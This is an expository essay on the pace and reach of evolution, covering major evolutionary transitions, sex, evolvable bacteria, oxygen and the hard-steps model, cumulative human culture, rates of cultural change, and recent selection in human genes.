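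Before chromosomes, each extra gene was a risk because a daughter cell might not inherit a complete set. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, reports that selection in such cells would favour a few inefficient, all-purpose enzymes over a larger set of specialised ones. Chromosomes removed that limit. They could evolve without foresight because cells whose daughters got complete sets of genes had an immediate advantage. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* makes the general point that mundane selective pressures can drive a transition that radically changes what can evolve afterwards.

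Cells with a nucleus, which make up all animals, plants and fungi, arose when two unrelated organisms joined. A bacterium came to live inside an archaeon, a single-celled organism that looks like a bacterium but belongs to a separate group. Biologists disagree about how the bacterium got in. The host may already have been able to swallow other cells, or the two may have begun by exchanging nutrients. Szathmáry leans towards the first explanation but admits that the question is less clear than it was 20 years earlier.

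The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the cell's energy. With more energy available per gene, the host's descendants could maintain many more genes. Stretches of DNA from the mitochondria, called introns, probably then spread into the host's genes and broke up its compact genome. A cell has to cut introns out of its working copy of a gene before it builds the protein. The nucleus helps by separating gene copying from protein building. Szathmáry thinks some form of sex must also have evolved early, because introns spread poorly through a population that never mixes its genes.

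By the end of this process, neither partner could reproduce alone. A mitochondrion was passed on only if its host cell reproduced, so harming the host for a short-term gain tended to hurt the mitochondrion's own prospects too. Selection could now act on a new kind of individual, with two sets of genes of different origins.

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, use these two features as a test. The parts must have lost the ability to reproduce except as part of the whole, and they must have very little conflict with one another. Mitochondria and their hosts pass. Beans and the bacteria in their roots fail, because the plant can grow and reproduce without the bacteria, and there is still enough conflict that uncooperative bacteria can do well.

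This test leaves out several of the original eight transitions, and critics have long complained that the list mixes unlike events. Herron (2021), in *What are the major transitions?*, recounts that the biologist David Queller suggested in a review that the 1995 book on the subject was really two books, one about inheritance and one about cooperation. The genetic code, for example, changed inheritance without creating a new kind of individual. Herron compares the problem to that of Pluto, which astronomers stopped calling a planet because it lacked a property the other planets shared. Herron would count only changes that produce a new population of evolving individuals, which removes the genetic code and human language and adds some close partnerships between species. Szathmáry, however, considers it a strength that the approach covers both inheritance and cooperation.

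Societies with language are on Szathmáry's list but not on Herron's, so the choice of definition matters here. West and colleagues judge that humans fail both parts of their test. This shows only that a human society is not an organism, which is not evidence against the stage model. Language could change how evolution works without turning societies into organisms, much as the genetic code changed inheritance without producing a new kind of individual.

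A transition does not always have large consequences. More than a billion years ago, a cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium whose descendants became chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture light. More than 500,000 species of land plants descend from that cell, according to Mills, Macalady and colleagues (*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, 2025). An amoeba called *Paulinella* also took in a photosynthetic bacterium, of a different kind, about 100 million years ago, but only three known species descend from it. The change in heredity was similar in both cases, so something else, such as an early start or a lack of competitors, must explain most of the difference.

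### Sex and the speed of adaptation

Szathmáry dropped sex from the revised list of major transitions because a mating pair does not go on to reproduce as a pair. But the evidence that sex affects the speed of evolution is much more direct than the equivalent evidence for most transitions, because biologists can remove sex from a population and observe the effect.

The geneticists Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller explained how sex could speed up adaptation. Imagine a population of a million microbes, each with one copy of every gene. Two useful mutations, A and B, have appeared in different individuals. Each mutation gives its carriers a 5 per cent advantage, and both spread until half the population has A and the other half has B. An individual with both would do better still.

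Without sex, a double mutant can appear only if B arises again in a descendant of the first A, or A arises again in a descendant of the first B. If the chance of this is one in 100 million per birth, it happens about once every 100 generations in a population of this size. About nine in ten of these double mutants die out by chance while they are still rare, so it takes something like 1,000 generations to get one that lasts.

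With sex, the two mutations can come together in one generation. If everyone mates at random, half of the matings are between an A and a B. If the two genes are on different chromosomes, a quarter of the offspring of those matings inherit both mutations. So an eighth of the next generation, about 125,000 individuals, has the combination that took the asexual population 1,000 generations to produce.

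The example overstates the benefit of sex a little. Recombination also breaks up good combinations of genes, and the gain is much smaller if useful mutations are so rare that one has usually finished spreading before the next appears. But sex can also separate a useful mutation from harmful ones, which are often present in the individual where it arises. Without sex, they have to spread or die out together.

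Gray and Goddard (2012), in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, tested how sex affects adaptation, using yeast populations that differed only in whether they could have sex. The yeast went through 300 generations of ordinary cell division, and the sexual populations also had 11 rounds of sex. They also varied the mutation rate and kept some populations in stressful conditions and others in easy ones. They concluded that sex helps populations adapt by separating useful mutations from harmful ones.

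*Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci* found better support for Fisher and Muller's explanation. In its experiment, small algae-eating animals had to adapt to salty water and poor food, and sex sped up the very early stages of adaptation by bringing together useful variants of different genes. These variants need not be new mutations. In the yeast experiments that *Embracing Complexity* reviews, populations that began with a lot of genetic variety adapted mostly through variants they already had, and sex made this more efficient.

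Sex is a product of evolution that changed how variants come together, and it often makes adaptation faster. Melián, Alonso and colleagues (2012), in *Does Sex Speed Up Evolutionary Rate and Increase Biodiversity?*, note that most studies find faster evolution with sex, but that sex can also slow evolution down, for instance because finding a mate takes time and energy or because sex removes major rearrangements of the genome.

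### Bacteria that evolved to mutate in the right place

Evolution can also change how often mutations happen. In a long-running experiment with the gut bacterium *E. coli*, six of the 12 populations lost some of their ability to repair DNA, and their rates of single-letter mutations rose about 100-fold, according to *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*. Most of these populations later evolved lower rates. A high mutation rate produces more useful mutations but also more harmful ones, which keep arising after the most useful changes have spread.

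A lineage would do much better to mutate often only where mutations are likely to help. Whether selection can bring this about is controversial, because selection can't favour a trait for benefits that have yet to appear. Wagner (2022) observed that there was still little experimental evidence that selection could favour evolvability, the capacity to produce useful heritable variation.

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) describes an experiment in which the ability to evolve might itself evolve. The researchers used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium with two forms that suit different conditions. One makes cellulose and forms a mat at the surface of the liquid, where there is oxygen. The other makes no cellulose and does well once a mat exists. The researchers started each culture with cells of one form, all descended from a single cell, and after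 a few days looked for mutants of the other form. If they found one, they used it to start the next culture and waited for a mutation back. If they found none, they declared the lineage extinct and replaced it with a copy of one that had succeeded.

The researchers used four groups of eight lineages. Ordinary selection favoured fast-growing cells within each culture, while the researchers' rule favoured the lineages in each group that could switch reliably.

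Like the *E. coli*, two of the four groups lost DNA repair, and their mutation rates rose 300-fold and 350-fold across the whole genome. A third group died out at the 48th switch. The fourth made 80 switches over 720 days of growth and evolved a more precise response.

In this group, mutations in many different genes caused the early switches, but one regulatory gene gradually came to cause most of them. It contained a sequence of seven DNA letters, GGTGCCC, that the cell sometimes copied twice by mistake. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so seven extra letters garble everything after them and disable the gene, which turned cellulose production on. Deleting the extra copy turned production off again. So did adding two more copies, because three extra copies make 21 letters, a multiple of three. More repeats also made copying mistakes more likely. With six copies of the sequence,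 this kind of mutation was over 10,000 times as common in the gene as it had been in the ancestor, while the mutation rate elsewhere did not rise.

Once lineages began switching in this way, their extinction rate fell from 26 to 10 per cent per switch. They also picked up additional mutations in 21 per cent of these switches, compared with 6 per cent of switches made by other means, and some of those mutations helped the bacteria grow. Lineages that switch early have more time to adapt to other things.

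The gene's history answers part of the objection about foresight. Before the repeats became established, the gene had mutated 24 times, and each mutation switched the cell to the form favoured at the time. Several restored the gene's effect by making the cell read it more often, and genes that a cell reads more often also mutate more. So each mutation helped immediately, and the higher mutation rate was a side effect that selection among lineages could then build on.

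Barnett and colleagues also tested 32 lineages that already had one extra copy of the sequence. These lineages had only 24 hours for each switch, and their populations were a thirtieth of the size. Every lineage that made the first switch by losing the extra copy failed at the second. The survivors had gained three more copies instead, and the lineages still alive after ten switches had eight extra copies on average.

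The researchers call their selection regime "contrived". They enforced competition among lineages far more strictly than is usual in nature, and without the replacement rule all four groups would have died out early. Only one of the four groups evolved the mutable gene. The bacteria also had to switch repeatedly between the same two forms, so they evolved a kind of memory of past conditions but no special ability to solve new problems. But disease-causing bacteria face recurring challenges too, from the host's immune system, and they have similar repeats in many of the genes that affect how they interact with the host. The experiment makes it more plausible that selection also produced those repeats.

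### Oxygen

When organisms change their environment, they can affect others that are only distantly related to them. The largest known example is the oxygen in the air, which comes almost entirely from photosynthesis. The bacteria that first evolved oxygen-producing photosynthesis used sunlight to split water and released the oxygen as waste.

For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the atmosphere had practically no oxygen. Oxygen rose permanently above 0.001 per cent of today's level between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, in what geologists call the Great Oxidation Event. It then stayed well below today's level for more than a billion years, and settled near it only 420 to 400 million years ago. Mills and colleagues compare these dates with estimates of how much oxygen different forms of life need.

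| | Oxygen required, as a share of today's level | When the air reliably had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with a nucleus | 0.001–0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | About 0.1–1% | Disputed |
| Humans | 53–59% | 420–400 million years ago |
| Open fires | About 88% | Around the same time as for humans |

The human figure comes from the highest permanent settlements. If these estimates are right, neither people nor industry based on burning things could have lasted during the first 91 per cent of Earth's history, however intelligent an earlier animal had been. It is less clear whether a lack of oxygen delayed the first animals. Some estimates suggest there was enough for them hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils, in which case something else delayed them.

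Oxygen made these forms of life possible but did not produce them. It also created new habitats without destroying all the old ones, since microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in places such as seabed mud. Oxygen therefore widened the range of what could evolve, but this does not show that mutation or selection became faster.

### The hard-steps model

Intelligence may also have arrived late because it required several very unlikely events. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed this in 1983 after noticing that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. Nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution with the lifetime of a star, so it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence usually took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it usually took much less time, Carter argued, we should have appeared much earlier. But if it usually takes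 far longer, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do tend to produce it fairly late.

Suppose that there are n such "hard steps", which must happen in order, and that each has a small, constant chance of happening in any million years. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then roughly proportional to t^n. On the rare planets where they all happen before life becomes impossible at time T, the average time of the last step is

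T × n/(n + 1)

If Earth stayed habitable for 10 billion years, one step would finish after 5 billion years on average and two steps after 6.7 billion, which is why Carter expected no more than two. Later models suggest that Earth will become uninhabitable long before the Sun dies, perhaps a billion years from now, which would make the habitable period about 5.6 billion years. Five steps would then finish after 4.7 billion years on average, and humans appeared after about 4.6 billion.

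The model also predicts that the steps will be evenly spaced on average, even if some are much harder than others. The average gap should be T/(n + 1), or about 0.9 billion years here. Popular candidates for the five steps are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. According to Mills and colleagues, the earliest clear evidence for these steps is spaced 0.84 billion years apart on average. This fits the prediction well, but it would be more impressive if people had settled on five steps before they knew the dates. Published proposals have ranged from two to ten.

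Mills and colleagues think there may be no hard steps. These events seem improbable mainly because each appears to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for that. Life or complex cells may have evolved several times, with all but one line dying out and leaving no recognisable fossils. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that a second cell had acquired its own chloroplasts. Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have taken the available living space, so later ones never got started. The first success can also destroy the conditions that made it possible. Oxygen, for example, probably prevents life from originating again in the open today.

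If the steps were not improbable, something else must explain why they took so long. Mills and colleagues suggest that no step could happen until conditions were suitable for it. Carter had found it hard to think of any reason for such a delay, but the oxygen record provides one, at least for complex cells and humans.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have falsified the hard-steps model, and both accounts could be partly true. An event can be impossible before a certain date and still very unlikely after it. The rise of oxygen may itself have been improbable, which would only move the hard step from biology to geology. Oxygen also doesn't explain why humans took another 400 million years to appear once the air was suitable. Astronomers may eventually be able to help. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old enough Earth-like planets if Mills and colleagues are right, and rare if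 photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen was a hard step.

Neither account implies that human intelligence is a new stage, since both concern how long it took to arrive. In the simplest version of the hard-steps model, once one step is complete, the chance of the next happening in any given million years stays constant. Mills and colleagues prefer an account in which that chance depends instead on the state of the planet, which earlier organisms helped to change.

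### Is changing the environment a cause of evolution?

When organisms change the conditions that they and others live in, biologists call it niche construction. Kevin Laland and colleagues count it as a cause of evolution in its own right, while Thom Scott-Phillips and others reply that selection remains the explanation.

Explaining beaver evolution only by which beavers do best in a pond leaves out the fact that beavers made the pond by building a dam. A landslide can also block a stream, but beavers build dams in much the same way for thousands of generations, so their ponds keep favouring the same traits. This is a reason to treat dam-building as a cause of evolution. However, selection can explain why beavers build dams, since those that did so left more offspring. If the pond favours better swimmers, that is also because they leave more offspring. The pond affects which variants succeed,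 as a change in climate would, but it does not replace selection.

Both sides can accept all of this, so much of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. But oxygen gives Laland's side some extra support. Selection explains why bacteria evolved to split water and why later organisms evolved to use oxygen, but the oxygen built up as a waste product, not because it would later be useful to animals. To explain why large animals became possible when they did, we need both selection and the bacteria's effect on the air.

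The sceptics are right that selection has followed the same principle throughout, whether it acts on loose genes, chromosomes or whole animals. But evolution can follow that principle at almost any pace. Kimura's formula for neutral changes, for example, applies both to the *E. coli* with damaged DNA repair and to their ancestors, although the mutation rate μ is about 100 times as high in the former. The principle also doesn't determine which organisms are possible. It was the same before chromosomes evolved, when genes were loose and a cell could hardly have maintained a hundred essential ones.

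Pace and reach can change in opposite directions. Multicellular life made trees and elephants possible, but these usually adapt more slowly than bacteria because they have smaller populations and far fewer generations per century. So the major transitions are good evidence that products of evolution can change how it works, but weaker evidence that such changes speed it up. Supporters of the stage model need evidence about intelligence itself to show that it did both.

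## How human learning came to accumulate, and how fast culture changes

*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that the human brain has about as many neurons as a primate brain of its size should have. At least in its cells, then, it isn't the new kind of organ we might expect if human intelligence began a new stage of evolution. The usual estimate is 86 billion neurons, which researchers get by turning brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. The estimate comes from only four brains, which critics consider too few, but Roberto Lent, who helped develop the method, defends the number in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025).

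It matters that the human brain is a primate brain, because primate brains gain less weight than other mammals' brains as they add neurons. According to *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, brain mass rises with the number of neurons to the power of 1.13 in primates and about 1.29 in other mammals, so ten times as many neurons make a primate brain about 13 times as heavy and another mammal's brain nearly 20 times as heavy. This may be why a capuchin monkey, with a 52-gram brain, behaves more flexibly than a capybara, with a 75-gram brain.

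Elephants have more neurons than we do, but fewer outside the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, 97.5 per cent of them in the cerebellum. That leaves about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. The human cortex alone has 12 to 16 billion, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

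Neuron counts don't measure how neurons are connected, so they can't rule out an important change in wiring. They are also compatible with the rapid growth that Venditti and colleagues found on the human branch, since a brain can get large quickly and still be built like other primate brains. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) studied 233 fossils from the past 3.2 million years. It estimated a typical change of 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, almost exactly the median in field studies of living species. More notably, the changes added up in one direction during two long periods.

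### How culture accumulates

An ordinary primate brain could still have extraordinary effects if individuals passed on what they learned. Culture is cumulative when socially learned knowledge builds up beyond anything one person could invent in a lifetime. According to *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, this requires someone to come up with improvements and others to copy them accurately enough to keep them.

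Accuracy matters more as techniques get longer. Suppose that making a fish trap takes 20 steps and that a learner gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. Only 12 per cent of learners will get all 20 right. If they get each step right 99 per cent of the time, 82 per cent will. Early cells with loose genes had the same problem. Teaching and language help people pass on long techniques, somewhat as chromosomes helped cells pass on large sets of genes.

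A larger population also helps. If 12 per cent of learners master the whole trap, a village with five learners has a slightly more than even chance of losing the method in one generation. A village with 20 learners keeps it more than nine times in ten, as long as the next generation can tell whose trap works and copies that person. Some learners will change a step, by accident or on purpose, and a few of these changes will help the trap catch more fish. If people copy the better trap, the improvement becomes the starting point for the next one, which researchers call the ratchet effect.

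Laboratory experiments broadly fit this picture. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews studies in which chains of volunteers copy and alter things such as paper aeroplanes and baskets. Improvements are more likely to build up when people can teach or talk, and in groups that are larger or only partly connected. Partial connection probably helps because people who can all see one another's work soon settle on the same design, while separate groups keep trying different designs that they can later combine.

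Combining existing techniques into new ones can make the number of techniques grow faster and faster, even if people get no better at inventing. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs and 20 make 190, so doubling the techniques roughly quadruples the pairs. If people turned a constant share of the pairs into new techniques each year, the number of techniques would grow at a rate roughly proportional to its square. This is the hyperbolic case, p = 2, of the growth equation. Real growth is likely to be slower, because most pairs are useless and people have limited time to try them.

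Some inventions change how culture accumulates. Writing lets a learner check a step in a procedure against a page, and better food production can support more people to invent things. *Game-Changing Innovations* models a culture that alters the conditions of its own evolution, and finds that such a culture can shift abruptly without biological change. So archaeologists who find a burst of new tools can't assume that brains had changed. The burst may not even be real, because an incomplete record can make gradual change look sudden.

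### Open-ended culture

Some animal cultures also seem to accumulate improvements. Cranes and hoofed animals reintroduced to the wild had largely lost their migration routes. According to *Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning*, they gradually regained them, and over generations the routes became straighter and better suited to the landscape. This may not take much thought, since *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduced such improvements in simulated animals without sophisticated communication or reasoning.

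Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude from cases like these that neither accumulation nor accurate copying sets human culture apart. They compared it with animal cultures and with two other ways of passing on traits without changing genes. In epigenetic inheritance, offspring inherit chemical marks that affect how genes work. In parental effects, a parent influences its young in other ways, as a mother may do. All of these can accumulate changes, but outside humans they eventually reach limits, just as a migration route can't get shorter than a straight line.

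Morgan's explanation is that people can plan in nested steps. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), he gives the example of making his sons' breakfast, which requires him to fetch the pots, combine the ingredients, cook them and serve the food. Each of these goals has its own steps in a particular order. An animal that can't keep a sub-goal in mind can't learn a procedure that depends on one, however accurately it copies. People can keep sub-goals in mind, so one person after another can add steps within the existing steps of a procedure.

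This is still a hypothesis, and some evidence supports the older emphasis on copying. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave cognitive tests to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did better only at social learning, according to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*. But elaborate planning might develop later in childhood, in which case these tests would have missed it.

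Researchers also disagree about how much animal cultures improve. *The transition from animal to human culture* holds that they generally don't, which would make accumulation nearly unique to humans. Both sides agree that human culture is open-ended. But human ancestors made stone hand axes for more than a million years with only modest changes, so either open-endedness arrived late or it can go unused for a very long time. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) treats open-endedness as something that evolved.

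In the stage model, this is a claim about what evolution can produce, and it could be true even if culture changed no faster than bodies.

### Improvement without understanding

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success mainly to inherited know-how and much less to individual brainpower. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the solid part for two days before baking it. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but enough poison could remain to cause harm over many years. A clever person who relied on their own experience might well decide the extra work was pointless, and so be less safe than someone who did as their mother did.

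An experiment in Lille, France, tested whether a device could improve in this way without anyone understanding it better. The device was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 arrangements. A wheel gathers speed more easily with its weights close to the centre. It also gets a better start if its centre of mass is high and towards the front, but that means moving some weights outwards, so the fastest wheels are a compromise between the two.

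The researchers recruited 140 students and put them in 28 chains of five. Each student had five attempts. Everyone after the first in a chain could see the last two arrangements the previous student had tried and how fast they went. Students earned more if their own wheels and the next student's were fast. After their attempts, they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would win, or whether the two would tie. In half of the chains, students also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast.

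In the chains without theories, average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154. Understanding didn't improve, as the average test score was 4.6 out of ten for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth. Guessing would give about 3.3.

Theories made no clear difference to the speed of the wheels. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one covering both principles, and 18 got an irrelevant one. Students who inherited a theory about just one principle did better on questions about that principle and worse on questions about the other, probably because they had tried a narrower range of wheels.

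This is good evidence that a technology can improve without better understanding, but it doesn't show that reasoning contributed little. A chain could try at most 25 of the 20,736 arrangements, and the students chose them using useful hunches about where to put the weights. The researchers think these hunches certainly sped up the improvement. The students also knew that they wanted a fast wheel and saw the speed of every attempt, whereas manioc growers can't see how much poison is left in their food.

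Five short turns may also be too few for good theories to develop. By the end of the chains, students who had inherited a theory understood the wheel slightly better than those who hadn't. A correct theory can replace a great many trials, because someone who has it can calculate a good arrangement before building anything. It can also lead to inventions that small changes would probably never produce, such as the nuclear reactor.

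But physicists inherit their theories too, and few could have worked out nuclear physics alone. Henrich's case is strongest for traditional techniques with many steps and slow or hidden effects. Reasoning contributes more where people can test an explanation and pass it on, although it still relies on knowledge that others have preserved.

### Measuring the pace

To compare culture with biology, researchers need a unit that works for both teeth and arrowheads. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane defined one called the darwin. If a trait has an average size of x₁ at one time and x₂ at a later time, its rate of change in darwins is

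|ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

where Δt is the time between them in millions of years. One darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.72, in a million years. If blades get longer by a tenth in a century, from 10 centimetres to 11, that is 0.095 divided by 0.0001, or about 950 darwins. The logarithms make a 10 per cent change count the same in a mouse's tooth as in a house.

Measured rates fall as the interval gets longer, partly because changes often reverse. If the average beak in a finch population gets larger in a drought and smaller again when the rain returns, the yearly rates are high but the rate over the whole period is close to zero. Bodies can also change only so far before they stop working well, so dividing that limited change by a longer time gives a lower rate. In Gingerich's data, the long-term rate of change in brain size was 0.00011 standard deviations per generation, more than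 a thousand times lower than the rate from one generation to the next.

Errors have the same effect. Suppose potters never change the size of their pots, but two samples of pots happen to differ by 1 per cent. This looks like a rate of about 10,000 darwins if the samples are a year apart, but only about 10 if they are a thousand years apart. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, shuffled real data to pair each time interval with a random amount of change. In their largest data set, with 5,886 measurements of body-size evolution, a curve fitted to the real rates explained 86.9 per cent of the variation, while curves fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6 per cent on average. Nearly all of the apparent speeding-up over short intervals could therefore be an illusion.

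Archaeologists tend to measure recent cultural changes over shorter intervals than ancient ones, which makes recent rates look higher. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, thinks this explains at least part of the apparent acceleration of culture in the archaeological record.

### Arrowheads and pop songs

Perreault compared 573 rates of change in artefacts such as arrowheads, pots, pipes and houses with 503 rates in animals. To allow for the interval effect, he fitted a separate line to each group and compared the lines at the same interval.

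| Interval | Typical change in animals | Typical change in artefacts | Artefact rate ÷ animal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.5 |
| 50 years | 3% | 11% | 3 |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% | 6 |

The 50-year figures are calculated from Perreault's fitted lines. The comparison is least reliable over short intervals, where errors of 1 per cent would hide the difference. Over a thousand years, errors are a much less likely explanation for the difference.

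The lines also suggest why artefacts change more. When the interval is ten times longer, the change on a logarithmic scale is about 2.5 times larger for artefacts and 1.6 times larger for animals. It would be ten times larger if change were steady in one direction, and about 3.2 times larger if it followed a random walk. Artefacts seem to change more freely than bodies, which selection tends to keep near a size that works. This is only a rough guide, because each line combines many unrelated objects or species.

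Perreault's method could underestimate how fast culture changes. When a style changes very quickly, archaeologists can't easily tell whether the locals altered it or new people moved in, so such cases may be missing from the data. He also used only simple measurements such as length and thickness, which would miss a change like adding a camera to a telephone without changing its size.

In 2020, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues got a less dramatic result for modern culture. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they tracked traits in 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from the *British Medical Journal*. The traits included loud guitars, engine power and how much novelists wrote about the English aristocracy. Over roughly half a century in each case, they changed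 at about the same pace as traits in Darwin's finches, two kinds of moth and a snail.

One explanation is that audiences like things to be new, but not too new. Musicians drop loud guitars when people tire of them and bring them back when they sound fresh. Lambert and colleagues attribute the lack of long-term change to "some constraining force", according to Cosmos' *Modern culture isn't evolving that quickly*. Individual works can come and go faster without the music itself changing quickly. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, found that the number of albums reaching the top each year had risen from about a dozen to about 40 over three decades.

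The two comparisons conflict less than they seem to. Perreault compared artefacts with animals in general, while Lambert and colleagues chose animals that biologists had studied in the hope of seeing them evolve. Over 50 years, Perreault's lines show artefacts changing only about three times as fast as animals, and animals that evolve unusually fast could easily make up that difference.

Perreault points out in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that the animals in the 2020 study also have generations of about a year. He thinks the fair comparison is with a species that breeds as slowly as we do. Leroi replies that a year is a reasonable generation time for a pop song too, but agrees that even the slowest cultural traits change faster than human bodies. He also expects that computers, which the study left out, evolve very fast.

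The songs and novels give some support to the steady-process view, since people copy, vary and select them, and they change no faster than moths evolve. But human generations last 20 years or more, so matching a moth's rate is a large change for our species. Culture lets people adapt several times within one lifetime and learn from anyone, not just inherit from their parents. This supports the stage model's claim that intelligence changed how adaptation works.

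The measured increase in pace is much smaller than supporters of the stage model usually suppose. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Believer expected brains to be roughly a thousand times faster than natural selection, while Perreault's largest figure is about six times. But Believer was talking about the design of complicated machines, which neither study measured. The length of arrowheads could have stayed the same for centuries even if their makers' descendants invented the telescope in that time.

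## What human activity has done to the evolution of genes

The first people to milk cattle, sheep and goats changed their descendants' genes without meaning to. Milk contains lactose, a sugar that the body can absorb only after the enzyme lactase splits it. Babies make plenty of lactase, but most people, like other mammals, make much less after weaning, and milk can then give them cramps or diarrhoea. Within the last 10,000 years, some populations evolved lactase persistence, meaning that adults keep making the enzyme. About a third of humanity can now drink milk throughout life without trouble, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*.

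The usual explanation is that the gene variants for lactase persistence spread after people began herding. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009), in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, point out that the European variant was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe, and that it would have been of little use to anyone without fresh milk. Selection also favoured such variants in several other populations in Eurasia and Africa (Stock and Wells, *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, 2023).

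But milk use alone doesn't explain the variant's spread. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2022) compared ancient DNA with nearly 7,000 traces of animal fat from old pots. Europeans were using milk by about 7000 BC, but the variant did not become common until about 1000 BC. The amount of milk people used at different times did not help predict its rise. Signs of famine and of crowded settlement, where disease spreads easily, predicted it better. Milk can give adults without the variant diarrhoea, which is a nuisance if they are well fed but can kill them if they are already starving or ill.

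*Precision nutrition across climates* notes that Central Asian herders consume a great deal of dairy but mostly lack lactase persistence. This may be partly because fermenting milk into yoghurt or cheese removes much of the lactose. Culture therefore created the selection for lactase persistence and also a way to consume dairy without it.

### Did human evolution speed up?

In *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution*, Hawks, Wang and colleagues (2007) argued that human evolution as a whole got faster, which one gene alone can't show. When a useful variant spreads quickly, the DNA on either side spreads with it, and recombination takes many generations to break up the stretch. A long stretch that many people share therefore suggests recent selection, and its length gives a rough date. Hawks and colleagues found so many young stretches in the DNA of living people that they inferred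 a great acceleration over the past 40,000 years. They calculated that if selection had always worked at the recent rate, humans and chimpanzees would differ by an implausibly large number of adaptive changes.

They attributed this to population growth. Ten times as many people should produce about ten times as many useful mutations, each with about the same chance of spreading through the whole population. Farming would then have sped up genetic evolution simply by feeding more people.

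This method detects recent selection much better than old selection. Once everyone carries a variant, there is nothing left to compare it with, and recombination eventually erases the long shared stretches of DNA. Hawks and colleagues tried to allow for this, but such stretches can also appear without selection when a population shrinks and then grows.

Ancient DNA avoids much of the problem, because researchers can see how common a variant was at different dates. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people.

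A variant can become more common without helping anyone. Migrants may bring it with them, or it may spread by luck, which geneticists call drift. To allow for both, Akbari and colleagues measured how closely each person was related to every other and used this to predict how common each variant should be. They then asked whether knowing when people had lived improved the prediction. In simplified form, their model is

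ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + s·t + effect of relatedness

Here p is the variant's frequency, a is a constant, t is time in units of two generations (58 years) and s is the strength of selection. The last term accounts for migration and drift, so s differs clearly from zero only if the variant rose or fell more consistently than expected from those two alone. For the variants that passed the test, the median strength was 0.86 per cent, enough to take a variant from 10 per cent of the population's gene copies to about 33 per cent in 10,000 years.

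Variants that affect height seem to have undergone overwhelming selection, but the signal disappears once this correction is made. Akbari and colleagues also set a stricter threshold than usual and checked their method on simulated populations. Of 38 sites that earlier studies had reported as under selection outside one complicated group of immune genes, 20 failed the new test, mostly because those studies had not fully allowed for mixing between populations.

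In the genome, 479 sites each have a better than 99 per cent probability of having been under selection. A looser threshold suggests that the true number is above 3,800. Yet steady selection in one direction accounts for only about 2 per cent of the change in variant frequencies. Drift, migration and selection that kept changing direction account for nearly all the rest.

Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, found only 31 clear signals of selection in 7,244 people from five world regions. Their sample was less than half the size of the West Eurasian one, and they used different methods, so the two counts don't directly conflict, but the West Eurasian figure may not apply everywhere.

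Akbari and colleagues have some evidence that selection got stronger. It acted more intensely on immune and metabolic traits in the Bronze Age than before farming, perhaps because of new diets, larger populations and life among farm animals. Human populations also differ completely at only a handful of sites, when they should differ completely at many if thousands of variants had been under such selection for tens of thousands of years. Another possible reason for so few complete differences is that selection often reversed. One variant that makes tuberculosis much more dangerous rose from almost nothing to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3 per cent.

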